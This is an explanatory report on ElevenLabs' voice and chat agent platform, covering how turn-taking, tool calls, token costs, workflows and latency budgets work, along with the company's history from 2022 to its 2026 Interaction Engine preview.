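# ElevenLabs' Interaction Engine and its plan to become the interaction layer for AI

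## What ElevenLabs announced and how a voice agent works

ElevenLabs is a technology company that began in 2022 by turning text into speech and now also sells software for building voice and chat agents. On 11 November 2026, at its New York Summit, the company said it was building "the interaction layer for AI" and previewed, but did not release, a system called Interaction Engine. According to Murphy (2026), in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, the engine handles turn-taking and interruptions so that an agent starts and stops speaking at the right moments. It can also pick a language model for each part of an exchange, with a cheaper model for simple sorting of requests and a frontier model (one of the most capable and usually most expensive) for harder ones. Murphy gives no release date for the engine.

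"Interaction layer" is ElevenLabs' name for the software between people and AI models, which handles listening, speaking, timing, memory and channels such as phone or chat. Ashley Kramer, the company's chief revenue officer, said in an interview reported in *AI agent orchestration gets a voice with IBM and ElevenLabs* (Anthony, 2026) that a large client already runs many agents, IBM's software coordinates them, and ElevenLabs puts "the interaction on top of it". IBM also supplies knowledge of the client's policies and systems, which the layer lacks on its own.

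### One question, stage by stage

ElevenLabs lists four components in its voice agents: a speech-to-text model, a language model, a text-to-speech model and a turn-taking model that controls timing. Limebear's *Interaction models*, an explainer on the company's website, follows a customer's spoken question to a support agent: "Has my order shipped yet, or is it still processing?"

The caller's voice arrives as a stream of audio over an internet connection that stays open in both directions. The speech-to-text model converts this audio to text, running about 150 milliseconds (ms) behind the voice. A plain transcript leaves out tone and pacing. Two OpenAI engineers, Uberti and Malkani (2026), stress this weakness in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. Limebear writes that ElevenLabs' components pass each other "rich context" as well as text, but in the article's example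 of an angry caller, the agent recognizes the frustration from the words alone.

While transcription is still running, the turn-taking model estimates whether the caller has finished. If so, the language model starts generating a reply. Besides the caller's question, its input includes the conversation so far, the business's standing instructions (the system prompt), the results of earlier lookups and the caller's order record. Other software has to supply the order record. In Limebear's example, that software retrieves it from the business's systems and adds it to the model's input.

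The other common route is a tool call. The model writes a structured request that names a function and supplies the details it needs, the business's software runs the function, and the result goes back to the model as text. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* gives a small example in which a function called get_weather takes a city's name and returns a sentence about its weather. An order lookup would similarly take an order number and return a status. The application keeps control of permissions and records. ElevenLabs' agents can run such a lookup while they are speaking, so the caller need not wait in silence.

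The text-to-speech model then converts the written reply to audio. ElevenLabs' low-latency model, Flash v2.5, does this in under 75 ms. The caller hears the start of the reply while the model is still producing the rest.

By ElevenLabs' own figures, the two speech stages together take about 225 ms. Limebear puts the whole cycle at under a second in some configurations. The stages overlap, so the sum is rough, but if a reply takes a full second, most of the delay comes from deciding that the caller has finished, the language model, lookups and the network.

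### Why timing is hard

A one-second pause is long in conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept the silence between turns short, and the average gap in each language was within 250 ms of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives that mean as 208 ms, with averages ranging from about 7 ms in Japanese to about 469 ms in Danish.

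These figures cover yes/no questions and their answers. The researchers counted nods and audible intakes of breath as responses, so the gaps are shorter than they would be if only speech counted. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) lists 236 ms for English from that study but 410 to 480 ms from older ones. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages with an average of only 59 ms. A gap of about 200 ms is a fair summary of the research, but averages differ between studies.

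The number is surprising because people need at least 600 ms to prepare even one word, so they must start composing a reply before the other person has stopped. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) describes a quiz experiment that tested this. The experimenters placed the decisive clue, such as "007", either in the middle of a question or at its end. Participants answered about 300 ms sooner when the clue came early, which suggests that they had begun planning while still listening. Even then they took 650 ms on average. Meyer adds that everyday talk is quick partly because people don't always have to answer what was just said. In one German corpus, 23% of the speech segments were backchannels, short sounds such as "uhu" that encourage the other person to go on.

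Listeners also read meaning into long gaps. Levinson and Torreira report that silences of 700 ms or more tend to precede refusals and other unwelcome responses, and that listeners begin to expect bad news after about 600 ms. The finding in the title of *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* is relevant to support calls because the caller and agent are strangers. These studies concern people talking to people, and callers may well forgive software more. But an agent that replies in just under a second is already in the range where a person's silence sounds like reluctance.

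An agent could reply faster if it knew when the caller had finished. The simplest method combines a timer with a voice activity detector, a small model that classifies audio as speech or not speech. Older systems ended the caller's turn after about 300 ms of silence, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In a 2025 talk, *Why ChatGPT Keeps Interrupting You*, Tom Shapland of LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, said the usual rule was half a second.

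No timer setting works well, because pauses inside a turn are on average longer than gaps between turns, by about 140 ms, or a quarter, in research that Levinson and Torreira cite. A timer short enough to match human speed will go off while people are thinking. A longer one delays every reply, and a half-second timer lasts more than twice the average human gap before the language model has started. In the order question, "Has my order shipped yet" is already a complete question, so if the caller hesitates before "or is it still processing?", an agent that relies on silence may answer the first half while the caller is asking the second.

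Better detectors use more than silence. The LiveKit model that Shapland demonstrated reads the last four turns of the conversation and estimates whether the current turn is complete. If it seems unfinished, the system waits longer. LiveKit's newer default, which Campbell (2026) describes in *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents*, works directly on the audio and combines the words with intonation and rhythm. Shapland conceded that no approach had perfected turn detection. A system can also start generating a reply before it is sure the caller has finished, as people do, and discard it if the caller goes on. This saves time but wastes some of the language model's work.

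When a caller speaks while the agent is silent, according to Campbell, the system has to judge whether the caller has finished. When the caller speaks over the agent, it has to judge whether the caller wants the agent to stop. If so, the system cuts the audio and gives up the turn; otherwise it keeps speaking. Levinson and Torreira examined 200 overlaps from recorded telephone conversations in English and found a backchannel or brief word of agreement in 73% of them. An agent that stopped at every sound would therefore stop repeatedly for callers who were only saying "mm-hm", but if it ignored every short sound, it would talk over "no" and "wait". The caller may also interrupt while the agent is looking something up. In the guide to its own voice system, OpenAI leaves the application to decide whether to finish or cancel that work.

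### Three designs

The agent in the order example is a **separate-stage pipeline**, which runs speech-to-text, a language model and text-to-speech in sequence. The industry also calls this design "cascaded", and OpenAI calls it "chained". Developers can inspect the text between stages and replace one component without rebuilding the rest. However, each stage adds delay, and *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that errors accumulate from one stage to the next.

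A **speech-to-speech model** takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate transcription step. It can respond to tone as well as words, and it usually answers sooner. Most of these models depend on a separate turn detector, so the conversation still runs one turn at a time.

A **full-duplex model** listens and speaks at the same time and needs no separate detector to trigger its replies. It processes the conversation in short slices, as brief as 80 to 100 ms in the system *D2* (2026) presents, and in each slice it either speaks or stays silent. Developers train this timing into the model instead of writing rules for it.

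In practice, these categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Lu and colleagues found that more than a dozen recent systems are presented as full-duplex but differ substantially in what they can do. *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes a pipeline that achieves full-duplex conversation by cutting long turns into very short ones, and notes that most deployed systems are still pipelines. ElevenLabs mainly uses pipelines too. Limebear describes the company's architecture as cascaded, though ElevenLabs' documentation also lists a Realtime model for voice agents.

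Shapland argued in 2025 that pipelines made more commercial sense because the full-duplex models of the time were small and poor at following instructions, and because businesses wanted control over details such as how brand names are pronounced. OpenAI has since tried to address the first problem with GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that hands difficult work to a separate language model. With either approach, a company still has to choose and pay for a language model.

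### Tokens and the cost of a turn

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Models that work on sound also use tokens, but they need many more of them. Lu and colleagues cite Mimi, a program that converts speech into 12.5 frames per second with eight tokens in each, so ten seconds of audio becomes 1,000 tokens. At the speaking rate in Meyer's German corpus, a transcript of the same ten seconds would contain perhaps 35 words, which makes text much more compact, though it leaves out how the words were said.

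ElevenLabs' *Optimizing LLM costs* names three main influences on the cost of running a language model: the tokens that go in, the tokens that come out, and the price per token of the chosen model. In a conversation the first of these grows quickly. The software company Elastic explains in its documentation for agent developers that each round includes all previous rounds as context. If the fixed instructions take up *P* tokens and each exchange adds *d* more, then over *n* turns the model reads about

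*nP* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. Take 2,000 tokens of instructions and 150 per exchange, figures chosen only for illustration. A call of 20 turns then requires the model to read 68,500 tokens, and a call of 40 turns 197,000, so doubling the length of the call nearly triples the reading. Tool calls add to this, because the model usually runs once to write the request and again to turn the result into a reply. Elastic counts the request itself, along with any internal reasoning, as output tokens.

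These charges come on top of the price of the call. ElevenLabs bills voice calls by duration and discounts silences longer than ten seconds by 95%, according to its page *How much does ElevenAgents cost?*. For calls that combine voice with text messages, the same page lists the language model's cost separately. OpenAI also splits the bill for GPT-Live, charging by the second for the voice session and separately for the model behind it.

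A model that takes half a second longer to begin its reply adds ten seconds of silence to a 20-turn call, some of it on turns where the caller has only confirmed a postcode. Unless the system switches models, the operator also pays the frontier model's usual rate to reprocess the whole conversation on those turns, the same rate as for a turn about a disputed bill.

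## 2022 to 2025: from text-to-speech to an agent platform

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski, who met at high school in Warsaw, founded ElevenLabs in April 2022. Dabkowski had been a machine learning engineer at Google and Staniszewski a deployment strategist at the data analysis company Palantir, and they had built small projects together at weekends. One of these, in early 2021, analyzed how a person spoke and suggested improvements. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, Staniszewski said the idea for the company came in late 2021, when Dabkowski and his girlfriend put on a foreign film in Polish. Such films traditionally have a single narrator who reads every part, male and female, in the same flat tone. The founders wanted viewers to hear the original voices and delivery in their own language.

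Dubbing was therefore the goal. The company emailed demo samples to more than a thousand YouTube creators, according to Air Street Press' *ElevenLabs and the voice frontier* (2025), an account of a conference talk with Staniszewski. About five were interested, but they asked for better voiceovers, which were simpler than dubbing. ElevenLabs turned to narration. During a private test in late 2022, an author pasted a whole book, section by section, into a text box that held about a tweet's worth. He then got the audiobook past the moderators of a platform that banned AI voices. Staniszewski recalls that the audiobook earned good reviews and that the author came back with other writers who wanted the tool.

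### The first speech model and its customers

ElevenLabs opened its platform to the public on 23 January 2023. According to *Synthetic Speech Startup ElevenLabs Raises $2M for AI Voices With Context-Relevant Emotion* (2023), it had about 500 users and another 5,000 people on a waiting list, and almost all of them made videos, newsletters, books or news. The service worked in English and Polish.

The first model, Eleven v1, based its tone on the surrounding text. A text-to-speech model predicts the next sounds much as a language model predicts the next token, but later words can change how a line should sound. Staniszewski's example is "What a wonderful day", which a narrator would read cheerfully unless the next words are "I said sarcastically". The model also took a voice as a second input, and learned which characteristics of it mattered instead of being given fixed features such as sex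 or age. Users could clone a voice from a recording as short as five seconds, though Staniszewski recommended a full minute.

Training such a model required recordings with accurate transcripts and notes on how people had said the words, and very few existed. ElevenLabs built a speech-to-text system for its own use. It also hired people to label emotion, and voice coaches trained them. Two years later the company began selling transcription as a product.

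By June 2023, ElevenLabs had more than a million registered users (ElevenLabs, 2023). Its business customers included the audiobook publisher Storytel and the game developers Embark Studios and Paradox Interactive. Because cloning made impersonation easier, the company released a tool that month for detecting audio made with its models. The dubbing product followed, and by January 2024 it could translate video into 29 languages while keeping the speaker's voice, according to Tech.eu's *Andreessen Horowitz-backed ElevenLabs raises $80M Series B for voice AI development* (2024).

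In June 2023, ElevenLabs had already named "conversational applications" as a market to build for, alongside publishing, gaming and entertainment. Maginative's *ElevenLabs Becomes First Voice AI Unicorn With $80 Million Series B* mentions chatbot builders such as FlowGPT among the company's partners in early 2024. At that point, ElevenLabs sold these developers only the voice, and they had to supply the rest of the agent themselves.

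### From a voice to a whole agent

A developer building a talking agent in mid-2024 needed a transcription service, a language model, a way to handle interruptions, and code that connected these to the voice quickly enough for conversation. Staniszewski says ElevenLabs saw its clients trying to do this and asked whether it could do the work for them.

The result was Conversational AI, announced on 3 December 2024. Tom's Guide's *ElevenLabs drops new conversational AI* (2024) explained that it was a pipeline, unlike ChatGPT's speech-to-speech voice mode, and that customers could choose a language model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic or connect their own. According to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Conversational AI*, developers mainly had to assemble a knowledge base, write the system prompt, connect the business's software and pick a voice. The lead engineer said this removed months of development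 (McKay, *ElevenLabs Launches New platform to Simplify Building Conversational AI Agents*). Business plans started at $0.10 a minute. ElevenLabs covered the language model's cost during the test period but intended to pass it on to customers later. ElevenLabs (2025) reported that developers had created more than 250,000 agents within two months.

ElevenLabs next launched Scribe, its first speech-to-text product, as Gülen (2025) reported on 27 February 2025 in *ElevenLabs’ new speech-to-text model claims 97% accuracy*. Scribe transcribed 99 languages, timestamped each word, separated speakers and tagged sounds such as laughter. Von Känel's launch post, *Meet Scribe*, gives figures of 96.7% for English and 98.7% for Italian, which it calls error rates but which are evidently accuracy scores. Developers working with recordings could now drop a separate transcription supplier. This did not apply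 to live agents, which need the words while the caller is still speaking. Von Känel promised a faster version "soon", and ElevenLabs announced it almost nine months later.

ElevenLabs released Conversational AI 2.0 on 31 May 2025, according to LatestLY's *ElevenLabs Introduces Conversational AI 2.0 With Advanced Features for Building Voice Agents* (2025). Its main addition was a turn-taking model that detected cues such as "um" and "ah". In the company's example, a caller says "let me just double check" and the agent waits while the caller looks for the information. It is hard to judge how much this improved on the first version. The company had said the previous December that the first version already used a model to predict when a speaker had finished, but in May it described that version's handling of conversation as a "Basic Conversational API". Neither announcement gives an error rate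 or a response time.

The rest of the release is easier to assess, because it took specific jobs away from developers:

- **Searching documents.** Version 2.0 added retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages in a business's documents and adds them to the language model's input. Developers no longer had to build that search themselves.
- **Supporting several languages.** The agent detected the caller's language. In the first version, someone had to switch it manually.
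- **Building a second agent for chat.** One definition now served both voice and text.
- **Making phone calls.** The first version could only receive calls, through the telephone service Twilio. The second could also place them, in batches if necessary, and connect to a company's existing phone system.

ElevenLabs also added an option to keep data in the European Union and compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital or a bank may be unable to buy without these features.

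### The argument that large labs would make ElevenLabs redundant

Pat Grady, a partner at Sequoia, which has invested in ElevenLabs, opened his interview with Staniszewski by recalling a common prediction that the company would be "roadkill" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models of labs such as OpenAI and Google. State of AI (2025) dates the episode to 1 July 2025.

There were good reasons to believe it. Labs with far more money and computing power were training speech-to-speech models. An agent built on one of these models has no text-to-speech stage, and text-to-speech was what ElevenLabs did best. Customers also gain speed and better tone, and deal with only one supplier. OpenAI made this case on 28 August 2025 in *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents*. The release added phone calling and easier connections to outside tools, and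 the new model cost 20% less than the previous one. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget that the single model eliminated "the latency of multimodel pipelines". ElevenLabs also faced competition from free software. After new open-source voice models appeared that spring, some AI influencers declared ElevenLabs dead, according to VentureBeat's *ElevenLabs debuts Conversational AI 2.0 voice assistants*.

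Staniszewski answered that ElevenLabs had kept to audio while most researchers worked on text or images. He estimated that there were 50 to 100 excellent audio researchers worldwide, and the company had hired remotely to reach them. Audio models were also small, so a lab's advantage in computing power mattered less than good data and design. ElevenLabs had also built products around its models for audiobooks, dubbing and agents, which he said kept helping it win against the labs.

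ElevenLabs did not need better language models than the labs to offer agents, because it could give customers a choice of models. If one supplier's model failed during a call, the platform could switch to another. A year later, ElevenLabs proposed a more complex system that would choose a model based on the difficulty of the request.

Staniszewski said at the conference that Air Street Press covered that "models will commoditize," so ElevenLabs had to build its ecosystem before it lost its research lead. Air Street Press also reported that audio models were getting larger and that he wished he had bought more processors earlier, which weakens the point about computing power. He told Grady that ElevenLabs used a pipeline in production because it was more reliable, but was also working on a "truly duplex" model and expected to deploy it soon.

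OpenAI's test results show why a business might have preferred the pipeline in 2025, and why that preference might not last. Its gpt-realtime model scored 30.5% on an audio test of following instructions over several turns and 66.5% on a test of calling software functions correctly. Those scores are low for a system that might issue refunds. But the previous model, from December 2024, had scored 20.6% and 49.7%, so OpenAI's models were improving quickly.

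In *The Future of Voice AI*, the investor Chelcie Taylor (2025) made a more detailed case for the product layer. She wrote that businesses need audit trails, analytics, connections to customer records, control over where their data is stored and a way to hand calls to staff, and that the labs were unlikely to build all this. She added that businesses wanted to use cheap models for routine tasks and expensive ones for complex reasoning. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's release covered part of her list, with connections to outside tools and support for keeping data in Europe. A lab would find it harder to copy ElevenLabs' neutrality. OpenAI has little reason to help a customer send half its calls to Google or Anthropic, whereas ElevenLabs can do so freely. But this leaves ElevenLabs dependent on companies that also compete with it, and Staniszewski acknowledged that a supplier might one day stop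 serving it.

Grady also suggested that in many businesses, agents were now held back by a lack of company rules and information rather than by the voice. Staniszewski agreed that the speech models, the language model and turn-taking were "just the enabler". Connecting an agent to a large company's phone and customer systems usually took the most time.

### A new name and the San Francisco Summit

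By late September 2025 the company had renamed Conversational AI to ElevenLabs Agents, explaining that the product could now type and take action as well as talk. It promised developers a visual tool for designing workflows and a way to test agents. It also reported that customers had created more than 2 million agents since launch, which had handled over 33 million conversations that year. That is about 16 conversations per agent, so a large share of the agents were probably experiments.

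ElevenLabs held its first Summit in San Francisco on 11 November 2025, and many of its announcements there concerned the work that follows a successful experiment. In *Where you build is who you are*, Li (2025) recounts an earlier conversation in which Staniszewski said, "It's easy to do a demo," and then listed the harder parts, such as testing, version control and monitoring. Jennifer Li works at Andreessen Horowitz, another of the company's investors. She also writes that ElevenLabs at first asked its engineers to handle sales to large businesses, then created roles that were 80% sales and 20% engineering.

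At the Summit, ElevenLabs introduced simulations, which let customers run an agent through past or invented conversations and check its tool calls before it spoke to real people. Version control let teams preview changes before deploying them. Ready-made connections to Salesforce, HubSpot, ServiceNow and Zendesk addressed the delay Staniszewski had described to Grady. Without these features, customers' engineers would have had to write much of this software themselves.

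The company also announced Scribe v2 Realtime, the live transcription model it had promised in February. It returns text in under 150 ms. ElevenLabs now had its own fast models for transcribing and generating speech, while customers still chose a language model to write the replies.

Another new feature, Agent Coaching & Evaluation, was supposed to help agents "learn from every interaction". The announcement describes it only as a "feedback-driven layer", without explaining how agents would learn. An agent might improve because someone rewrites its instructions or adds documents, or because the company retrains a model, and these methods differ greatly in cost and risk.

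ElevenLabs named two new enterprise customers, Square and MasterClass. Square, which makes payment software, was using ElevenLabs' agents to take restaurant orders by phone, including changes to a dish. MasterClass sells online courses, and its subscribers could talk to cloned voices of instructors such as Gordon Ramsay. The announcement credits ElevenLabs only with the voices, which makes the MasterClass work closer to the company's original business. On its Summit page, ElevenLabs reported that TELUS Digital had used agents as practice callers for new contact center staff and cut onboarding time by 20%. The creative business was still prominent at the Summit, where the company announced partnerships with the actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey.

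### How the company described itself

In January 2023 ElevenLabs considered itself "first and foremost a research company" and made software for "creators and publishers". That June its mission was "to be the ultimate tool for storytelling". By January 2025 it wanted "to be the voice of the digital world" and to make speech the standard for digital interaction, though it insisted it would remain an AI research company.

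With the September 2025 renaming, ElevenLabs introduced "a complete platform" for conversational agents. At the Summit two months later, it still presented its audio research first, but now said its tools were for "enterprises, developers, creators, and artists", in that order. Staniszewski called voice "essential infrastructure for AI agents and experiences".

These descriptions all focus on voice or audio. In September 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) wrote that it had built "a full interaction platform for AI", and that making AI sound human was "just the first step".

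## Early 2026: how ElevenAgents runs a conversation

Much of that platform was already in use in early 2026 as ElevenAgents, ElevenLabs' current name for its product for building voice and chat agents. Its central part is the orchestration engine, which assembles each request to the language model, calls the business's tools and moves the conversation from one stage to the next. *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine* explains how the engine works, and the company's documentation covers a separate set of timing controls. The business chooses the language models and most of the timing rules before the first call.

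### What the language model reads

Each request to the language model contains the system prompt, the conversation so far, relevant passages from the business's documents, and a description of every tool the model may use.

Finding the right passages is harder on a call than in a search box. A caller who has just heard the returns policy may ask, "What if I've opened it?", and a search for those words alone would find little. ElevenLabs uses several models for this step and says retrieval works even when the latest message is a follow-up or contains no question.

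Tools take up space too. For a tool called lookup_order, the model needs the name, a description of what the tool returns (the order's status, contents, shipping address and tracking number) and the input it must supply, an order ID. ElevenLabs recommends putting the conditions for using the tool in the system prompt rather than in the tool's description, for example as an instruction to look up the order after verifying the caller's identity. Several agents can then share one tool and use it at different points.

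The engine sends these descriptions with every request, even if the model doesn't use them. If ten tools take 100 tokens each, an illustrative figure, they add 20,000 tokens to the 68,500 required for the 20-turn call in the earlier example, an increase of 29%. ElevenLabs also warns that extra tools make it harder for the model to call the right ones in the right order.

The engine can save parts of a tool's result as named values, which ElevenLabs calls dynamic variables. If lookup_order returns "shipped", the engine can store that as the order's status and use it in the system prompt, a later tool call or a rule about what happens next. Model suppliers charge less for input they have recently processed if the beginning of the request is unchanged. A value in the system prompt that changes on every turn can therefore raise costs by preventing the discount. In fall 2026 ElevenLabs added a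 warning about this to its prompt editor.

After the call, a language model checks the transcript and tool records against the business's own criteria. The call counts as successful only if it meets all of them. ElevenLabs advises customers to use criteria that the model can check from the transcript alone. For example, the model could confirm that the agent gave the caller a tracking number, but not that the parcel arrived. An agent's success rate is therefore based on a model's judgment of what happened during the call.

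### When tools run

ElevenAgents has three timing modes for tools. In **immediate** mode, the default for quick lookups, the engine runs the tool as soon as the model requests it. The agent can say "Let me check that for you" in the meantime. According to ElevenLabs, customers can require such a phrase every time, turn it off, or have it depend on how long the tool has recently taken, an option that an April 2026 update extended to more tools.

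In **after-speech** mode, which the settings call "post-tool speech", the engine waits until the agent has finished talking before running the tool. ElevenLabs recommends this for actions with real consequences, such as taking a payment, transferring a call or ending it. The caller hears "I'm going to transfer you to billing now" and has a chance to object.

In **background** mode, the tool runs without pausing the conversation. This suits jobs such as sending an email or logging data, where the agent can reply without knowing the result. A single call about a refund might use immediate mode to find the order, after-speech mode to issue the refund and background mode to email the receipt.

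By default, a caller can interrupt the agent even while a tool is running. ElevenLabs' *Tool interruptions* describes two restrictions. A customer can block interruptions until the tool finishes, which protects a transfer in progress, or until the agent finishes its next reply, so that the caller hears a payment confirmation in full. If several tools run at once, the engine applies the strictest of their settings.

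### Workflows

ElevenLabs recommends a single agent for conversations that don't need to follow a strict order. For those that do, it offers workflows. A workflow is a directed graph, a set of stages joined by one-way arrows. Most stages are sub-agents, each with a narrow job. A sub-agent starts from the shared system prompt and adds its own instructions, tools and documents.

A refund workflow might have one stage to verify the caller's identity, another to find the order and a third to issue the refund. Only the third would have access to the refund tool. A caller could talk the model out of an instruction such as "never give a refund before checking identity", but the model still couldn't issue a refund during the identity check because it wouldn't have the tool. ElevenLabs rebuilds the agent at every transition as if it were new, so tools and instructions from the previous stage don't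 carry over. The conversation history does, so the caller doesn't have to repeat anything.

Separating the stages creates a problem that ElevenLabs calls "knowledge silos". A caller in the refund stage may ask about delivery times, and that stage's sub-agent may not have the delivery documents. The designer has to give it those documents or draw an arrow to a stage that has them. With enough of these exceptions, the workflow becomes harder to maintain than the single agent it replaced.

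An arrow can depend on a fixed condition or on a language model's judgment. A fixed condition might require that the identity check succeeded or that a stored value equals "verified". A model-judged condition is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "the caller wants a refund". The engine evaluates it at the same time as the active sub-agent's prompt but separately, so that the test doesn't affect the wording of the reply. ElevenLabs recommends fixed conditions where correctness is critical and model judgment where the engine has to interpret what the caller means.

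ElevenLabs' *Workflows* documentation page lists other kinds of stage that leave fewer decisions to the model. One speaks an exact text, such as a legal disclosure. Another always runs a particular tool, then follows one arrow if the tool succeeds and a different one if it fails. A sub-agent's tools, by contrast, run only when the model decides to call them.

ElevenLabs describes each sub-agent's configuration as "fully deterministic". This is true of its instructions, tools and documents, which the customer sets in advance. But the model still writes most replies, and it can misjudge whether a caller wants a refund. The engine has safeguards against repeatedly sending a caller through the same stages.

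Guardrails also work outside the prompt. The engine classifies messages from both the caller and the agent for risks including violence, harassment and self-harm, and ends the conversation if a message exceeds the customer's threshold. ElevenLabs says neither the caller nor the agent can bypass this. But classifiers make mistakes, and hanging up is a drastic response to a caller who mentions self-harm.

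Customers can also give each sub-agent a different language model. ElevenLabs gives the example of switching from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, cheap Google model, to a more powerful one for complex reasoning. A business could already use a cheap model to verify identity and a frontier model to handle a disputed bill. But unless the designer adds more stages, everything the caller says during the dispute goes to the frontier model, even a "yes" or a postcode. Interaction Engine is meant to choose the model automatically.

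Privacy rules narrow the choice of model further. ElevenAgents has a Zero Retention Mode for calls involving medical or similar data. In this mode, ElevenLabs stores nothing after the call and allows only models from suppliers that have agreed to do the same. When ElevenLabs published its account of the engine, the allowed models were Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A customer who wanted another model had to sign a separate agreement with its supplier and get ElevenLabs' approval.

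### Deciding when to speak

ElevenLabs introduced a new turn-taking system in February 2026 with Eleven v3 Conversational, a text-to-speech model for live dialogue. The model varies its tone with the conversation, and the turn-taking system decides when it should speak. According to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents*, the system uses signals from Scribe v2 Realtime, the company's live transcription model, to judge how a person is speaking. For example, faster, louder speech with repeated words often indicates panic.

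The same signals help with short words such as "yeah", which can be a complete answer or the start of a longer one. The transcript is identical in both cases, but ElevenLabs' *Expressive mode* explains that the system also considers prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. ElevenLabs promised "fewer interruptions" at launch but gave no error rate, so customers had to measure the improvement themselves. By June, ElevenLabs let them choose between two versions of the turn-taking model for each agent or workflow stage, which made the versions easy to compare.

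Customers can adjust how soon an agent replies. ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* lists three levels of **eagerness**. An eager agent replies as soon as it can, a normal one waits for a natural break, and a patient one waits longer. The company recommends patient mode for collecting phone numbers and email addresses, since people often pause between groups of digits. A related setting can detect when a caller is spelling something out and extend the wait automatically. Customers can also set eagerness separately for each workflow stage, so an agent can reply quickly in general conversation and wait longer when taking an account number.

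The **turn timeout** sets how long the agent waits for a silent caller, from 1 to 30 seconds, before it speaks again, perhaps to ask whether the caller is still there. ElevenLabs suggests 5 to 10 seconds for casual conversation and up to 30 when people need to think. This timeout is separate from the much shorter pause that ends an ordinary turn, so reducing it would not make the agent answer questions faster.

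The voice activity detector sometimes misses a caller's speech. An optional setting makes the system transcribe the accumulated audio again when the timeout expires. ElevenLabs doesn't apply its discount for silence to those turns.

If the language model is slow, a **soft timeout** can fill the gap. The engine starts a timer when it requests a reply, and if the timer runs out before the reply arrives, the agent says something like "Let me think..." while it waits. The default phrase is "Hhmmmm...yeah." A small language model can instead choose a phrase that fits the last few messages. ElevenLabs advises against "One second..." because nobody knows how long the reply will take.

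The soft timeout is off by default, and ElevenLabs recommends setting it to three seconds. That delay avoids needless fillers, but it leaves callers in silence for more than four times as long as the 700 ms pause that tends to precede bad news in human conversation. The minimum setting, half a second, would prevent such a long silence, but the agent would say "hmm" before many of its answers, and the answers would come no sooner.

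The agent starts speaking once it has received enough words of the reply and a comma, without waiting for a complete sentence. A reply such as "Yes, your order shipped on Tuesday" could therefore start sooner than one with no early comma, although ElevenLabs doesn't specify how many words are enough.

The caller may then talk over the agent. Customers can disable interruptions for messages such as safety instructions and list short affirmations, such as "okay" and "mm-hmm", that the agent should ignore. Limebear writes that this keeps the agent from losing its place whenever the caller interjects. But an impatient "okay" may mean that the caller has heard enough, so a word list has the same problem with "okay" that a transcript has with "yeah".

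LiveKit instead uses a model that analyzes the sound of the interruption. In LiveKit's tests on its own recordings, the model rejected 51% of the interruptions that a voice activity detector would have accepted. After half a second of overlapping speech, it caught every real interruption, but about one in seven of those it accepted was false (86% precision). ElevenLabs has not released comparable figures for its ignored terms.

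### A latency budget

ElevenLabs publishes latency figures for the two speech models and the orchestration engine, which adds less than 100 ms. The total delay before a reply also includes the time the system waits before deciding the caller has finished and the time the language model takes to produce its first token.

A wait of 500 ms is a reasonable assumption. Until fall 2026, ElevenLabs' live transcription service treated any silence threshold below 500 ms as 500 ms. Developers can buy that service separately from ElevenAgents, whose own turn-taking model may use a shorter or longer wait. The budget assumes 400 ms for the language model's first token, though this varies with the model, the length of the request and how busy the supplier is.

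| Component | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn wait | 500 ms | Assumed |
| Transcription, Scribe v2 Realtime | about 150 ms | Published |
| Orchestration engine | under 100 ms | Published |
| Language model's first token | 400 ms | Assumed |
| Text-to-speech, Flash v2.5 | about 75 ms | Published |
| Simple sum | up to about 1,225 ms | |

The published figures account for 325 ms, or just over a quarter of the total. Even if Flash produced sound instantly, the caller would wait more than 1.1 seconds. A shorter end-of-turn wait or a faster language model would shorten the delay much more. If the end-of-turn wait were 300 ms and the model's first token came after 250 ms, the total would fall to 875 ms.

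Scribe works while the caller is speaking and during the silence that follows, so its 150 ms normally fits inside the 500 ms wait. Subtracting those 150 ms from the simple sum leaves a budget of 1,075 ms.

The table leaves out other delays. The budget counts only the time to the first token, but the agent needs enough words to start speaking. If the opening phrase takes another ten tokens and the language model produces 100 a second, that adds 100 ms. Sound also has to travel from the caller to ElevenLabs and back. *Meet Flash*, ElevenLabs' launch announcement for Flash, gives the model's speed as "75ms + application & network latency", and a later footnote confirms that the 75 ms covers only the model's own processing.

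Some delay comes from how software splits up audio before sending it. ElevenLabs' software for connecting apps to agents used to send sound in 250 ms chunks, so the end of a caller's last word could wait up to a quarter of a second before leaving the device. A test version released around the start of February 2026 reduced the chunks to 100 ms. This saved up to 150 ms, twice the time Flash takes to generate speech, without changing any of the models.

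ElevenLabs also advertises a much lower number in *Interaction models for natural human AI communication*, where it writes that its agents are optimized for "sub-100ms turnaround on internal benchmarks" and that it aims for less than 200 ms with telephone systems. It doesn't define turnaround. Flash alone would use 75 ms of the 100, leaving 25 ms for the engine and the language model, so the figure almost certainly excludes part of the caller's wait.

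A tool call adds further delay because the language model has to run a second time. On the same assumptions, the call adds at least 400 ms plus the time the business's own system takes. Saying "Let me check that for you" is most useful on these turns.

The choice of voice also affects latency. Flash is fast, but ElevenLabs acknowledged at its launch that it had slightly lower quality and emotional depth than the Turbo models. In its account of the February release, ElevenLabs presents the new turn-taking model as part of v3 Conversational, the more expressive voice. The company gives no latency for that voice, so a customer who chose it could not assume the 75 ms in the table. ElevenLabs has since replaced v3 Conversational in this role with Eleven v4 Turbo, which takes about 100 ms.

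### Starting before the caller has finished

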